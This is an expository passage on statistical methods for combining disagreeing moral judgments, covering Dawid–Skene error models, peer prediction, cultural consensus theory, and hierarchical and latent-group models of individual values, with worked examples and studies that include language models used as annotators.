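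That certainty is not justified, because another set of estimates fits the votes exactly as well: judges 4 to 6 are always right, judges 1 to 3 are right 80% of the time, and E is impermissible. The algorithm reaches the first set because it started from vote shares that leaned towards "permissible".

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the EM algorithm often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. This was one reason they wrote software that fits a Bayesian version of the model. The Bayesian version puts a prior on each judge's table and averages over all the tables that remain plausible, whereas the EM algorithm uses only the best-fitting ones. The default prior has about the same effect as eight earlier cases on which the judge was right 60% of the time. With a uniform prior on the verdicts,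 applying this default to the single reliability of each judge in the example panel gives a probability of 0.86 for case C and 0.67 for case E.

Case C comes out higher than case E because the six judges in C's majority also permitted D, while the majority in E has no similar record of agreement. If those six judges were right, they were right twice, which makes them look more competent and their shared answer more credible.

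### A consistent minority and a shared mistake

Judges 7 to 9 may give more weight than their colleagues to a patient's right to refuse. The model has no parameter for this difference in weighting, so it can represent lasting disagreement with the majority only as lower reliability. It therefore treats a consistent minority as less competent. Their lower reliability scores make the majority's answer more probable, which lowers those scores again in the next round.

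Medical statisticians noticed the problem long ago. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied the same kind of model to the verdicts of three experienced radiologists who had checked the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. The second radiologist appeared to be the worst. His estimated false alarm rate was 3.5%, against about 1% for each of the others, and he missed 36% of true cases while they missed about 24%. Walter and Irwig give three possible explanations, which cannot be told apart from the verdicts alone: he may have been less accurate, he may have used different diagnostic criteria, or the other two may have tended to make the same mistakes.

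The third explanation would violate the assumption that judges' answers are independent *given the latent verdict*. That assumption allows judges to agree often, as long as the latent verdict accounts for all their agreement. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, and ethicists who had the same teachers could just as easily share a mistake. When judges make the same mistakes, they agree more often than independent judges would, so the model underestimates their error rates.

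Suppose that the six judges who permitted case C all learned one argument from the same textbook, and the four who forbade it all learned another argument from a different textbook. Each group then supplies one piece of evidence, the two cancel out, and the probability that the act is permissible is 0.5. If the six shared a source but the four reached their verdicts independently, then with a reliability of 0.8 the odds that the act is permissible are 4 to 4⁴, or 1 to 64, which is a probability of about 0.02.

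| Assumption about the judges | Case C | Case E |
|---|---|---|
| All have a reliability of 0.8 and err independently | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Reliabilities from one round of estimation | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Reliabilities from many rounds | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Reliabilities uncertain, with Pullin and colleagues' default prior | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Each bloc counts as one vote | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A modeller can sometimes detect dependence between judges. With yes-or-no verdicts and a full table for each judge, the model has to estimate two numbers per judge, plus the proportion of cases whose latent verdict is "permissible". Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent figures for seven unknowns. Three judges are therefore the minimum, but they leave no spare figures for testing the model. Four judges give 15 figures for nine unknowns,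 so the modeller can check whether the model fits the observed patterns. Walter and Irwig warn that this test may miss real dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes. The test also needs many cases, and an ethics panel that has judged only five has produced at most five patterns.

Dependence can also arise when some cases are harder than others. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that a judge behaves consistently and that her answer depends on the case only through its correct label. She is therefore as likely to be right about an agonising dilemma as about a trivial one. An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, drops this assumption:

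P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

On a case with an easiness near zero, even an able judge is right only about half the time, so the modeller learns little from a split vote. If reliability falls to 0.55 on ambiguous cases, the probability that the majority is right in a 6–4 vote is 0.60 instead of 0.94. This is a more believable account of cases C, D and E, but in the model each of them still has a correct answer.

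### Moral annotations and language models

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), the largest application to moral data, uses a variant of the Dawid–Skene model to compare language models with human annotators. Both judged whether a text expressed each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They did not judge whether acts were permissible, so the study bears on ethicists' verdicts only by analogy.

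| Corpus | Texts | Annotations | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 33,686 | 128,454 | 23 trained annotators |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 61,226 | 6 trained coders |
| News passages | 54,867 | 73,001 | 654 crowd workers |

The prior treated all proportions of positive texts as equally probable and weakly assumed that annotators are right more often than wrong. For a yes-or-no question, it set annotators' mean reliability at 0.8 but had only as much influence as two or three answers. Skorski and Landowska then added one language model at a time as an extra annotator and estimated its error table along with the other annotators'. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which newer models have since replaced.

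On average, the human annotators missed 52.7% of the texts that the statistical model classified as positive, while the language models missed 19.4%. The language models also had a higher false alarm rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for the annotators. When accuracy on positive and negative texts was averaged, the language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators, but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked slightly below the middle for fairness in the Reddit comments.

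A miss rate above 50% is surprising when the trained annotators' answers are the main evidence for the right answers. It results from how the model weighs a "yes" against a "no". The average Reddit coder missed 42.4% of the comments that expressed care and wrongly marked 5.3% of the others. At those rates, a "yes" multiplies the odds that care is present by 10.9, while a "no" divides them by only 2.2. Before accounting for how rare the value is, one coder who sees care outweighs two who do not and roughly balances three. The model can therefore classify a text as positive against the majority and count everyone in that majority as having missed the value, though they might have had a stricter idea of what counts as expressing care.

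The news corpus has only about 1.3 annotations per passage, so at least two-thirds of its passages have a single human annotation. For those passages, the correct label was inferred from two pieces of evidence, the human annotation and the language model's own answer. This probably inflates the language models' scores, which were especially high on this corpus.

Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to look at posts in which the language models had found much more moral content than the annotators. The expert agreed with the models' labels in most of them. This supports the claim that people miss moral content, but the evidence comes from one expert and from posts chosen for a single kind of disagreement. In one post, the writer asks whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", and Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority where no annotator had marked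 anything. Two competent readers could easily disagree about that post.

The paper presents its method as a way to capture "inherent human disagreement". The probabilities show where the correct label is in doubt, but the model assumes that every text has one correct label, so it treats all disagreement as somebody's error.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, used language models as the judges. They used a language model to shorten 42,501 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models then rated how acceptable the narrator's behaviour was, from 0 to 1, under each of five approaches: justice, virtue, deontology (an ethics of rules and duties), utilitarianism and common sense.

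The method assumes that each conflict has a latent verdict under each approach. Each model's ratings follow one of two bell-shaped curves, cut off at 0 and 1, depending on whether the latent verdict is "acceptable" or "immoral". The EM algorithm estimates the mean and spread of both curves for every model. GPT-3.5 separated the two kinds of conflict fairly well, with mean ratings of 0.55 and 0.27. Llama 2 hardly separated them, with means of 0.53 and 0.40, so its ratings had less influence on the result.

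To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that rated every conflict 0 or 1 at random. They measured each model's agreement with the combined verdict by its F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect match on the conflicts judged acceptable. When they simply averaged the ratings, the fake model scored 72 to 81, higher than any real model. The real models mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale, so an extreme rating from the fake model often decided which side of 0.5 the average fell on. When they weighted the ratings by reliability, the fake model scored only 42 to 56, and no real model's score changed by more than 0.1.

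This is good evidence that the method ignores noise. But random answers are the easiest kind of unreliability to detect, because they are unrelated to the rest of the data. The test did not include a rater with a coherent minority view, like judges 7 to 9. Yuan and colleagues aim for "coherence over correctness" and want to distinguish plausible alternative views from poor performance, but their formula cannot do so, because both make a model's ratings a poor guide to the consensus and reduce its weight.

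They also compared the combined verdicts of four models with ratings of 400 conflicts by non-experts recruited online. The verdicts matched the ratings on 56% of the conflicts under deontology and 61% under utilitarianism, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on the conflicts that people rated "totally" moral or immoral, so it was weakest on the ambiguous ones, where an adviser would need it most.

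### Whether experts err in this way

Evidence that expert judges make mistakes would strengthen the case for using the error model in ethics. One way to look for mistakes without knowing the correct answers is to change something that should not affect the judges' verdicts and see whether it does.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they varied the order of similar dilemmas, such as two versions of the trolley problem, one in which a bystander pushes a man in front of the trolley and one in which he diverts it with a switch. Order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other academics and of people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' Biased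 Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues were no less susceptible.

If latent verdicts exist, results like these limit how reliable judges can be. Suppose 70% of a panel would permit an act if they read about it before a companion case, and 50% if they read about it afterwards. At least 20% of the judges would then change their answer with the order, and each of them must be wrong in one of the two orders. The panel's average reliability across both orders can therefore be at most 0.90, whichever verdict is correct.

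The experiments therefore support the claim that expert verdicts contain error, but count against two of the model's other assumptions. A judge whose answer depends on what she has just read is not consistent. And if the whole panel reads the cases in the same order, the order shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so their errors are not independent. An organiser can deal with the second problem by giving each judge a different random order, so that the effects vary from judge to judge and the model can treat them as independent errors.

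Order effects do not explain why judges who read the same cases in the same order still disagree. If changing the order lowers the share of philosophers who judge an act permissible from 70% to 50%, at least 30% disagree with the rest in either order. Some of this disagreement may come from other mistakes, and some may come from different values.

### Cultural consensus theory

Cultural consensus theory began in anthropology as a way to infer a community's shared beliefs from people who know them to different degrees. It also estimates an answer key and each person's competence together, but the key is what the group believes. For ethicists, the latent verdict would be the profession's shared view of a case, whether or not that view is correct.

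McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe a Bayesian version. For each question, a person either knows the group's answer and reports it, or guesses. The probability that she knows it depends on her ability *a* and the difficulty *d* of the question, both between 0 and 1:

P(knows the answer) = a(1 − d) / [a(1 − d) + d(1 − a)]

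Someone with an ability of 0.8 knows the answer with probability 0.8 if the difficulty is 0.5, but only 0.5 if the difficulty is 0.8. Each person also has a bias, which is her probability of answering "true" when she guesses. All these quantities have uniform priors.

The theory assumes that the group has one answer key, and researchers have a rough check for this. They build a matrix of how often each pair of people agree, corrected for guessing. If there is one key, differences in competence should explain most of the agreement, because two people agree more often when both are competent. Researchers therefore compare the strongest pattern in the matrix with the second strongest by taking the ratio of the first two eigenvalues, and the usual standard is a ratio of 3 or more.

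McCoy and Prelec report ratios of 6.7 and 10.3 for two groups of dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were malignant. The ratio for the example panel is only 1.3 when each judge is counted as agreeing perfectly with herself, so one scale of competence explains little more of the panel's agreement than a second, unrelated pattern does. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the EM algorithm, run to convergence on the same votes, gave a near-certain answer for every case. The ratio is therefore worth checking before trusting any model with a single answer key. A ratio slightly below 3 does not necessarily rule out such a model, because the consensus model also did well on several sets of factual questions with ratios of about 2.7.

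The wording of the questions can also make a consensus model less accurate. McCoy and Prelec reversed half the questions in completed surveys, so that "true" became "false" and the correct answers changed accordingly. In four of the seven studies, the consensus model's performance fell to roughly chance, because a person's bias towards "true" no longer meant the same thing on every question. An ethics questionnaire that mixes "Is it permissible?" with "Is it wrong?" could cause the same problem unless the modeller first recoded the answers.

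### Peer prediction

The models described so far cannot identify when a well-informed minority is right on a single question. Peer prediction is meant to do this by using each judge's estimate of how the other judges will vote, in addition to her own answer.

McCoy and Prelec use the example of a misleading clue. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, that are equally probable at the start. If A is correct, 80% of people receive a clue that points to A. If B is correct, 70% still receive it. Everyone else receives a clue that points to B. Most people vote for A in either case, so the majority is wrong whenever B is correct. But people also know how common each clue is under each answer. Those with the first clue put the probability of A at 0.53 and expect about 75% of votes to go to A. Those with the second put it at 0.40 and expect 74%. If only 70% then vote for A, the result is below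 both predictions, which shows that B is correct. The rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people expected, called the surprisingly popular answer.

McCoy and Prelec built this idea into a Bayesian model that gives a probability for each answer and allows for noisy votes and predictions. They tested it on 490 questions from seven studies, about American state capitals, art prices, skin lesions and general knowledge. It made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. When they removed the predictions, its answers became almost identical to the majority's, so the predictions accounted for the improvement. None of the studies concerned morality, and all had an answer key.

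The method can reverse the Dawid–Skene result. Suppose that in case C the six judges who permit the act predict that 80% of the panel will permit it, and the four who forbid it predict 70%. The average prediction is 76%, but only 60% permit the act, so the method selects "impermissible" as the surprisingly popular answer.

This would be a reason to side with the minority if the four knew an argument that the six had not heard. They would recognise the obvious answer, expect most colleagues to give it, and reject it anyway. But the same numbers could come from four judges in a minority moral tradition who know that they are outnumbered and overestimate by how much. Their predictions would then reflect their experience of their colleagues and provide no hidden evidence about the act. The mathematics assumes that all the judges start from the same prior and know how common each clue is when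 each answer is correct. This simplification seems to work for state capitals, but ethicists may disagree about what counts as a clue. An organiser could get more from the predictions by asking the four for their reasons and putting those to the six, since a change of mind would suggest that the minority knew something the others had missed.

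## Models that treat disagreement as a difference in values

Experts may also disagree because each consistently applies a different standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists, with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience, to rate 360 answers from language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, the severity of any harm the answer might cause, and "boundaries" (how clearly it stated the limits of a chatbot's role). They were rating advice rather than the permissibility of acts, but their ratings depended partly on views about how a chatbot ought to treat a vulnerable person.

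Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on all eight factors. The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between raters or inconsistency within one rater. It ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where their scores lay about 0.60 points from their average. They disagreed least about answers on ADHD, where the distance was 0.46 points.

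Much of the disagreement was in one direction. Psychiatrist A, the most lenient, gave an average score of 4.19, and psychiatrist C, the strictest, gave 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13. In interviews after the rating, C reported giving a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

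The results are good evidence that the psychiatrists had different thresholds, but much weaker evidence that they had opposite preferences. When A gave a 4 on boundaries, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, so A's score hardly helps to predict C's. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits graded scales, was −0.20 on boundaries, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low, but a constant difference in strictness could also make alpha negative. For example, if three raters gave every answer a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5, although no two of them ranked any answers in opposite orders.

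An average can hide even a difference in thresholds. If psychiatrist A scores an answer 4 on boundaries and psychiatrist C scores it 2, the mean is 3. In the rubric, a 4 means a clear statement of the chatbot's role, a 2 means no disclaimer, and a 3 means a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks the answer fits the description of a 3. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages match no expert's standard, and that a program trained on them would learn a compromise nobody chose.

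Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study cannot show how often they would have contradicted themselves. They also explained their ratings afterwards, so the explanations may be partly rationalisation. But random inconsistency could not easily produce scores of 2 in 332 of 360 ratings. A Dawid–Skene model could represent C's strictness, but only as a pattern of errors about a correct score. A model needs parameters for what each judge values if it is to represent that strictness as a standard C holds.

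### A set of weights for each judge

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model whose parameters represent each judge's values. The judges were members of the public who had visited the Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each session, they saw 13 scenarios and chose whether the car should swerve or stay on course, which decided who would die.

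The model first represents each option by its features. The scenarios had 20 kinds of character, including an old man, a female doctor and a dog. The scenarios also varied in whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing on a red light. Kim and colleagues reduced these details to 18 features that were more abstract. For example, an old man and an old woman each add one to the count for "old".

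Each judge *i* has a weight for every feature, which is positive if the feature makes a character more worth saving in that judge's eyes. The utility of an option is the sum of the features of those it saves, each multiplied by its weight:

u(option) = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w₁₈ × f₁₈

A softmax rule then turns utilities into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each option's utility and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, this gives

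P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(swerve) − u(stay)]))

Suppose swerving would save three elderly pedestrians who are crossing on red, and staying on course would save the passengers, a child and two adults. In this example, with invented weights, one judge gives each person a weight of 1, plus 0.8 for a child, minus 0.3 for an elderly person and minus 0.4 for someone crossing on red. Swerving has a utility of 3 − 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.9 and staying has a utility of 3.8, so the probability that she chooses to swerve is 0.05. A second judge cares only about the number of lives, so both options have a utility of 3 and the probability that he chooses to swerve is 0.5.

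A vote can therefore split evenly either because every judge is nearly indifferent, like the second one here, or because half are almost certain of one answer and half of the other. Each judge's answers will vary from one similar case to the next only if the judges are nearly indifferent.

Response times offer some support for reading a probability near 0.5 as indecision. Kim and colleagues estimated the weights of 1,727 respondents in the United States and found that people took longer over scenarios where the model put their probability of swerving close to 0.5. The model had not used response times, so this is a fairly independent check, though people could also take longer over a crowded scenario because there is more to look at.

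The second level of the model describes the group. It assumes that the judges' weights follow a bell-shaped distribution in 18 dimensions:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group)

The mean, w_group, contains the group's average weight on each feature, which Kim and colleagues call the group's norm. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, Σ_group, measure how much members' weights on each feature differ. The off-diagonal entries measure how weights on different features vary together, for instance whether people who place a high value on infants also place a high value on pregnant women. Both levels have priors, and Bayes' rule updates the group's norm, its covariances and every judge's weights at the same time.

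As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 responses from 99 people in Denmark. They estimated a norm and a covariance matrix for Denmark, and a set of weights for each respondent. They display the weights of three respondents, which differ noticeably. But each person gave only 13 responses, fewer than the 18 weights the model estimates for them, so most of the information about any one respondent must come from the other 98.

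### Partial pooling

Statisticians call this borrowing of information partial pooling. It is a compromise between estimating each judge separately (no pooling) and giving all judges the same values (complete pooling). A simpler model with one number per judge shows the arithmetic. Suppose that judges in a group permit a certain kind of case 60% of the time on average, and that the differences between them follow the distribution Beta(6, 4). For a new judge, that distribution has the same effect as ten earlier verdicts, six of them permissive:

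estimate = (6 + verdicts permitting) / (10 + all verdicts)

| The judge's record | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted 0 of 2 cases | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Permitted 0 of 40 cases | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Two refusals are weak evidence that a judge is unusually strict, so her estimate stays near the group's average, but forty leave little doubt, and her estimate then depends mostly on her own record. The modeller does not have to decide in advance that the group's distribution is worth ten earlier verdicts, because a hierarchical model estimates that number from how much the judges differ. If their records varied so widely that the distribution was worth only one earlier verdict, the estimate after two refusals would be 0.20.

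Kim and colleagues' model uses the covariances between weights to estimate a judge's weights even on features she has never faced. If weights on infants and pregnant women are strongly correlated in her group, a judge who has saved infants in several scenarios gets a higher estimated weight on pregnant women before she has seen a scenario that includes one.

Kim and colleagues tested their hierarchical model on 10,000 respondents who had each completed a session. They drew groups of between 4 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight verdicts and predicted the other five. They compared it with models that used one set of weights for everybody and with a model that estimated each person in isolation. Larger groups improved the predictions of all the models except the last, which did not use other people's verdicts. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage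 over shared weights to its allowance for individual differences, and its advantage over isolated estimates to its use of information from the group. This is evidence that lay people's verdicts on one narrow type of dilemma contain stable personal patterns, but it does not show whether the verdicts of ethicists or clinicians do so to the same degree.

Partial pooling has since become common. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how language researchers model disagreement between annotators, the most successful models use it in some form, and none of the disagreement-aware models in the survey pool completely. The survey also notes that Bayesian versions of the error model pool partially when they draw annotators' reliabilities from a shared prior. A partially pooled model therefore treats disagreement as a difference in values only if it pools moral weights rather than reliabilities.

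Pooling makes a judge who belongs to a small moral minority look more conventional than she is if she has given few verdicts. The model does not treat her disagreement as a mistake, as an error model might, but it still shifts the estimate of her values towards the majority until she has answered enough cases to establish her position. The distortion can be small in an expert panel, where it is often feasible to ask each member dozens of questions. With the group distribution used in the table, 360 ratings would give a judge's own record 97% of the weight.

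### A vote among modelled voters

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that used the same data but made decisions by vote, without pooling. Its aim was to let a car act on public opinion in an emergency, when there was no time to consult anyone. The system is now of historical interest, but it shows clearly how a vote can turn what has been learned about people's values into a decision.

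The data were about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. The system works in four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate a separate set of 23 weights for each voter. The voter prefers outcome x to outcome z with probability Φ(β · (x − z)), where β is the voter's weights, x and z are lists of features, and Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point.
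3. Average the weights of all the voters to make one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the summary model to infer how the population would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The last step is easy. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a voting rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and moving an option up someone's ranking never hurts that option, then the rule will select the option with the highest average utility in the summary model, at least as a joint winner. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so a designer does not have to choose between those rules.

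However, the theorem concerns the rankings that the summary model generates, which may differ from those of the actual voters. Suppose that two judges mildly oppose an act, with a net utility of −1, and a third strongly favours it, with +4. Their probabilities of choosing it are 0.16, 0.16 and nearly 1, so the expected share of votes in favour is 44% and the act loses. But the average utility is +0.67, so the summary model chooses the act with a probability of 0.75. Averaging the judges' weights lets one judge with strong views outweigh two with mild ones, whereas a vote counts all three equally.

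In the Moral Machine data, the summary model usually made the same choice as a vote among the individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated the vote by sampling and found that, across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures don't measure whether either choice was right. With a panel of ten experts instead of 1.3 million voters, one member with extreme weights can move the average a long way, so the summary is more likely to differ from the vote.

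The models of individual voters were also rough. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters whose true weights were known, the system picked the right winner 84% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92% of the time with 100. The real voters had supplied about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues name Kim and colleagues' shared distribution as a remedy, because it lets millions of other answers inform each voter's model.

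They also report a second application with better-informed judges, in which some of the team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, on deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the models of those voters then predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The voters were not ethicists, but they knew the work, and the results suggest that a small panel willing to answer many questions can supply data that the website could not.

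### Assumptions about how values vary

A hierarchical model's results depend on how it assumes values are distributed and how it converts values into choices. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, examined both by refitting Kim and colleagues' model to a different set of lay judges, the participants in a German laboratory experiment. They drove through a virtual town or mountain landscape and had to choose which of two lanes of obstacles, mostly people, to hit. Sivill preferred this study partly because visitors to a game-like website may not take its questions seriously. The refitted model predicted 82% of decisions.

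Sivill improved accuracy by changing some of Kim and colleagues' statistical assumptions. Their prior on the correlations between weights favoured weak correlations, and accuracy was highest when Sivill removed that bias. Their prior on the spread of values assumed that people's weights lie close together. Replacing it with a half-Cauchy distribution, which allows for much larger differences, improved accuracy significantly. Sivill also tried replacing the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which has a similar shape but makes extreme values more common. A model with all these changes had the best result on a single split of the data, while the half-Cauchy prior alone gave the most consistent results across splits.

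The ethical criticism of the utility formula is that adding up weighted features and choosing the larger total resembles utilitarianism, so the model may impose that theory on judges who hold another. This is partly right. The formula can represent a duty not to use someone as a means as a feature with a large negative weight. But if that weight is −5 and each life counts for 1, saving six lives outweighs the duty. No finite weight can represent the view of a judge who thinks that no number of lives could justify the act. A weight of −5 would still predict her verdicts in a data set where no case has more than five lives at stake.

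Sivill tried to account for rules by using a questionnaire from the same experiment, in which participants scored general statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from 1 to 7. Centring each person's prior halfway between the group's norm and that person's questionnaire scores gave an accuracy of 85.5%, the highest in the study, though accuracy varied considerably between splits of the data. Sivill sees this as evidence that people balance rules against consequences. A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire added information about each participant, which would help prediction however they reasoned.

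The modeller also has to choose the features. When Sivill applied the model to 20 more varied dilemmas, such as ones about coma patients and bear attacks, accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven and then fell, and with eleven the computation did not converge. A judge may well care about something that no feature describes, and the model will then attribute her verdicts to whichever listed features correlate with it. Even the right features can create a problem. The German participants gave the young more weight than the elderly, so a machine that copied them would discriminate by age, even if it described their values accurately.

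For a divided expert panel, the bell curve may be the most important of these assumptions. It puts most judges near the average and few far from it. If half the panel gave a feature a weight of about +2 and the other half gave it about −2, the estimated norm would be near 0, a value that nobody held. Partial pooling would then pull a judge with few verdicts towards 0. Using Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, would not help much because it also has a single peak in the centre.

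### Latent groups

A model with latent groups allows the distribution of judges' values to have several peaks. It assumes that the population consists of a small number of groups with different values and infers from the verdicts how large each group is, what its members value and who probably belongs to it. The hidden labels in this model are the judges' groups, whereas in the Dawid–Skene model they are the correct verdicts for the cases.

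Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, used this approach to give a machine a form of moral uncertainty. They asked a roughly representative lay sample of 99 regular car commuters in the Netherlands to support or oppose each of 16 transport policies. The policies covered every combination of raising or lowering four things: vehicle tax (by €300 a year), commuting time (by 20 minutes a day), serious road injuries (by 100 a year) and road deaths (by 5 a year).

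The researchers settled on three groups and named them after what their members seemed to care about. Each number below is the weight a group gives to an increase, so a more negative number means stronger opposition.

| Group | Share of commuters | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-all's | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
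| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |

Martinho and colleagues compared models with one to four groups using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The criterion favoured four or more groups, but they kept three because a larger number would have been too hard to interpret and a fourth improved the fit only modestly. The groups therefore summarise the commuters' choices and do not show that Dutch society contains exactly three moral outlooks.

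To turn groups into moral uncertainty, Martinho and colleagues adapted a method associated with MacAskill, which scores an act by how strongly each ethical theory favours it, weighted by one's credence in the theory. They treated each group's weights as a moral theory and replaced the credence with the group's share of the population:

V(policy) = the sum, over the groups, of (group's share) × (the policy's utility for that group)

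The machine might have to choose between a policy that lowers tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths, and one that does the opposite. The Want-it-all group prefers the safer policy by 4.1 units of utility. The Financially-driven group prefers the other by 3.8, and the Efficient group by 3.3. Weighting these preferences by each group's share gives the safer policy an advantage of about 1.4, so the machine selects it.

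Two machines, one with the three groups and one that assumed all commuters had the same values, then chose between 5,000 random pairs of policies. They disagreed on 85 of them, or 1.7%. Martinho and colleagues regard these cases as a hint that moral uncertainty matters. But the low figure is what one should expect from the formula. When every group's utility is a weighted sum of the same four features, a weighted average of those utilities is also a weighted sum of the four features:

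Σ P(t) × (w_t · x) = (Σ P(t) × w_t) · x

Here P(t) is the share of group t, w_t contains the group's weights and x contains the policy's features. The right-hand side is the utility of a single imaginary commuter with average weights. The "uncertain" machine therefore makes the same choices as a machine that is certain of those average weights, and the groups affect its decisions only through the average. The separate groups would matter if the machine also used them for something else, such as reporting that two groups opposed the chosen policy.

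If a population share is used in place of credence, the number also describes the commuters sampled rather than a degree of belief in a theory. Had the sample included more people on low incomes, the machine's "credence" would probably have changed even if no one had offered a moral argument.

### The mix of judges on a panel

The example panel shows how much depends on who the judges are. Call cases like C and D, which divided the ten judges in the same way, C-type cases. Suppose there are two latent groups, and that members of group 1 permit a C-type case with probability 0.9 and members of group 2 with probability 0.1. Before seeing any verdicts, the modeller thinks a judge equally likely to belong to either group. If the judge permits both C and D, the odds that she belongs to group 1 are

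(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 81

which is a probability of 0.99. A judge who forbids both has a probability of 0.01. The model therefore assigns judges 1 to 6 to group 1 and judges 7 to 10 to group 2, with little doubt about any of them.

The tallies alone could not have justified dividing the judges into two groups. If all ten judges belonged to one group whose members permitted each case with probability 0.6, independently from case to case, the same six would rarely have permitted both C and D. The observed pattern is about 115 times as probable with two groups in a 60–40 mix. This ratio somewhat overstates the support for the two-group model, because the model's probabilities were chosen to fit the panel, but it shows why repeated verdicts from the same people are more informative than separate polls on each case.

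Case E is a reason to doubt that the panel has only two groups. Group 1 splits evenly on it, and three of the four members of group 2 permit it. A modeller could keep the two groups and treat E as a different type of case, or could split the panel into four groups, one for each pattern of verdicts on C, D and E, with judge 10 alone in the fourth. Ten judges and five cases are too few to choose between these descriptions.

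Now suppose that someone has to predict how a further judge will vote on a new C-type case. With a 60–40 mix of groups, the probability that she will permit it is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

If the organisers had recruited from elsewhere and assembled a 30–70 mix, the forecast probability of "permissible" would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The act and each group's values are the same in both calculations, but the change in whom the organisers invite moves the forecast from a probable "permissible" to a probable "impermissible".

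Information about the individual judge reduces this dependence:

| What the modeller knows about the next judge | 60–40 mix | 30–70 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| She permitted case C | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| She forbade case C | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| She belongs to group 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| She belongs to group 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The mix does not affect the last two rows. An adviser can report that group 1 would almost certainly permit an act and group 2 would almost certainly forbid it, and that report does not depend on whom the recruiters chose. But a report of 0.58 describes only one particular panel, and nothing in the model can show whether 60–40 was the right mix.

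The verdicts also cannot show that the groups differ in values. Six judges who shared a mistake would produce the same pattern on C and D, and the model would assign them to group 1 with the same probability.

### Recent models and expert judges

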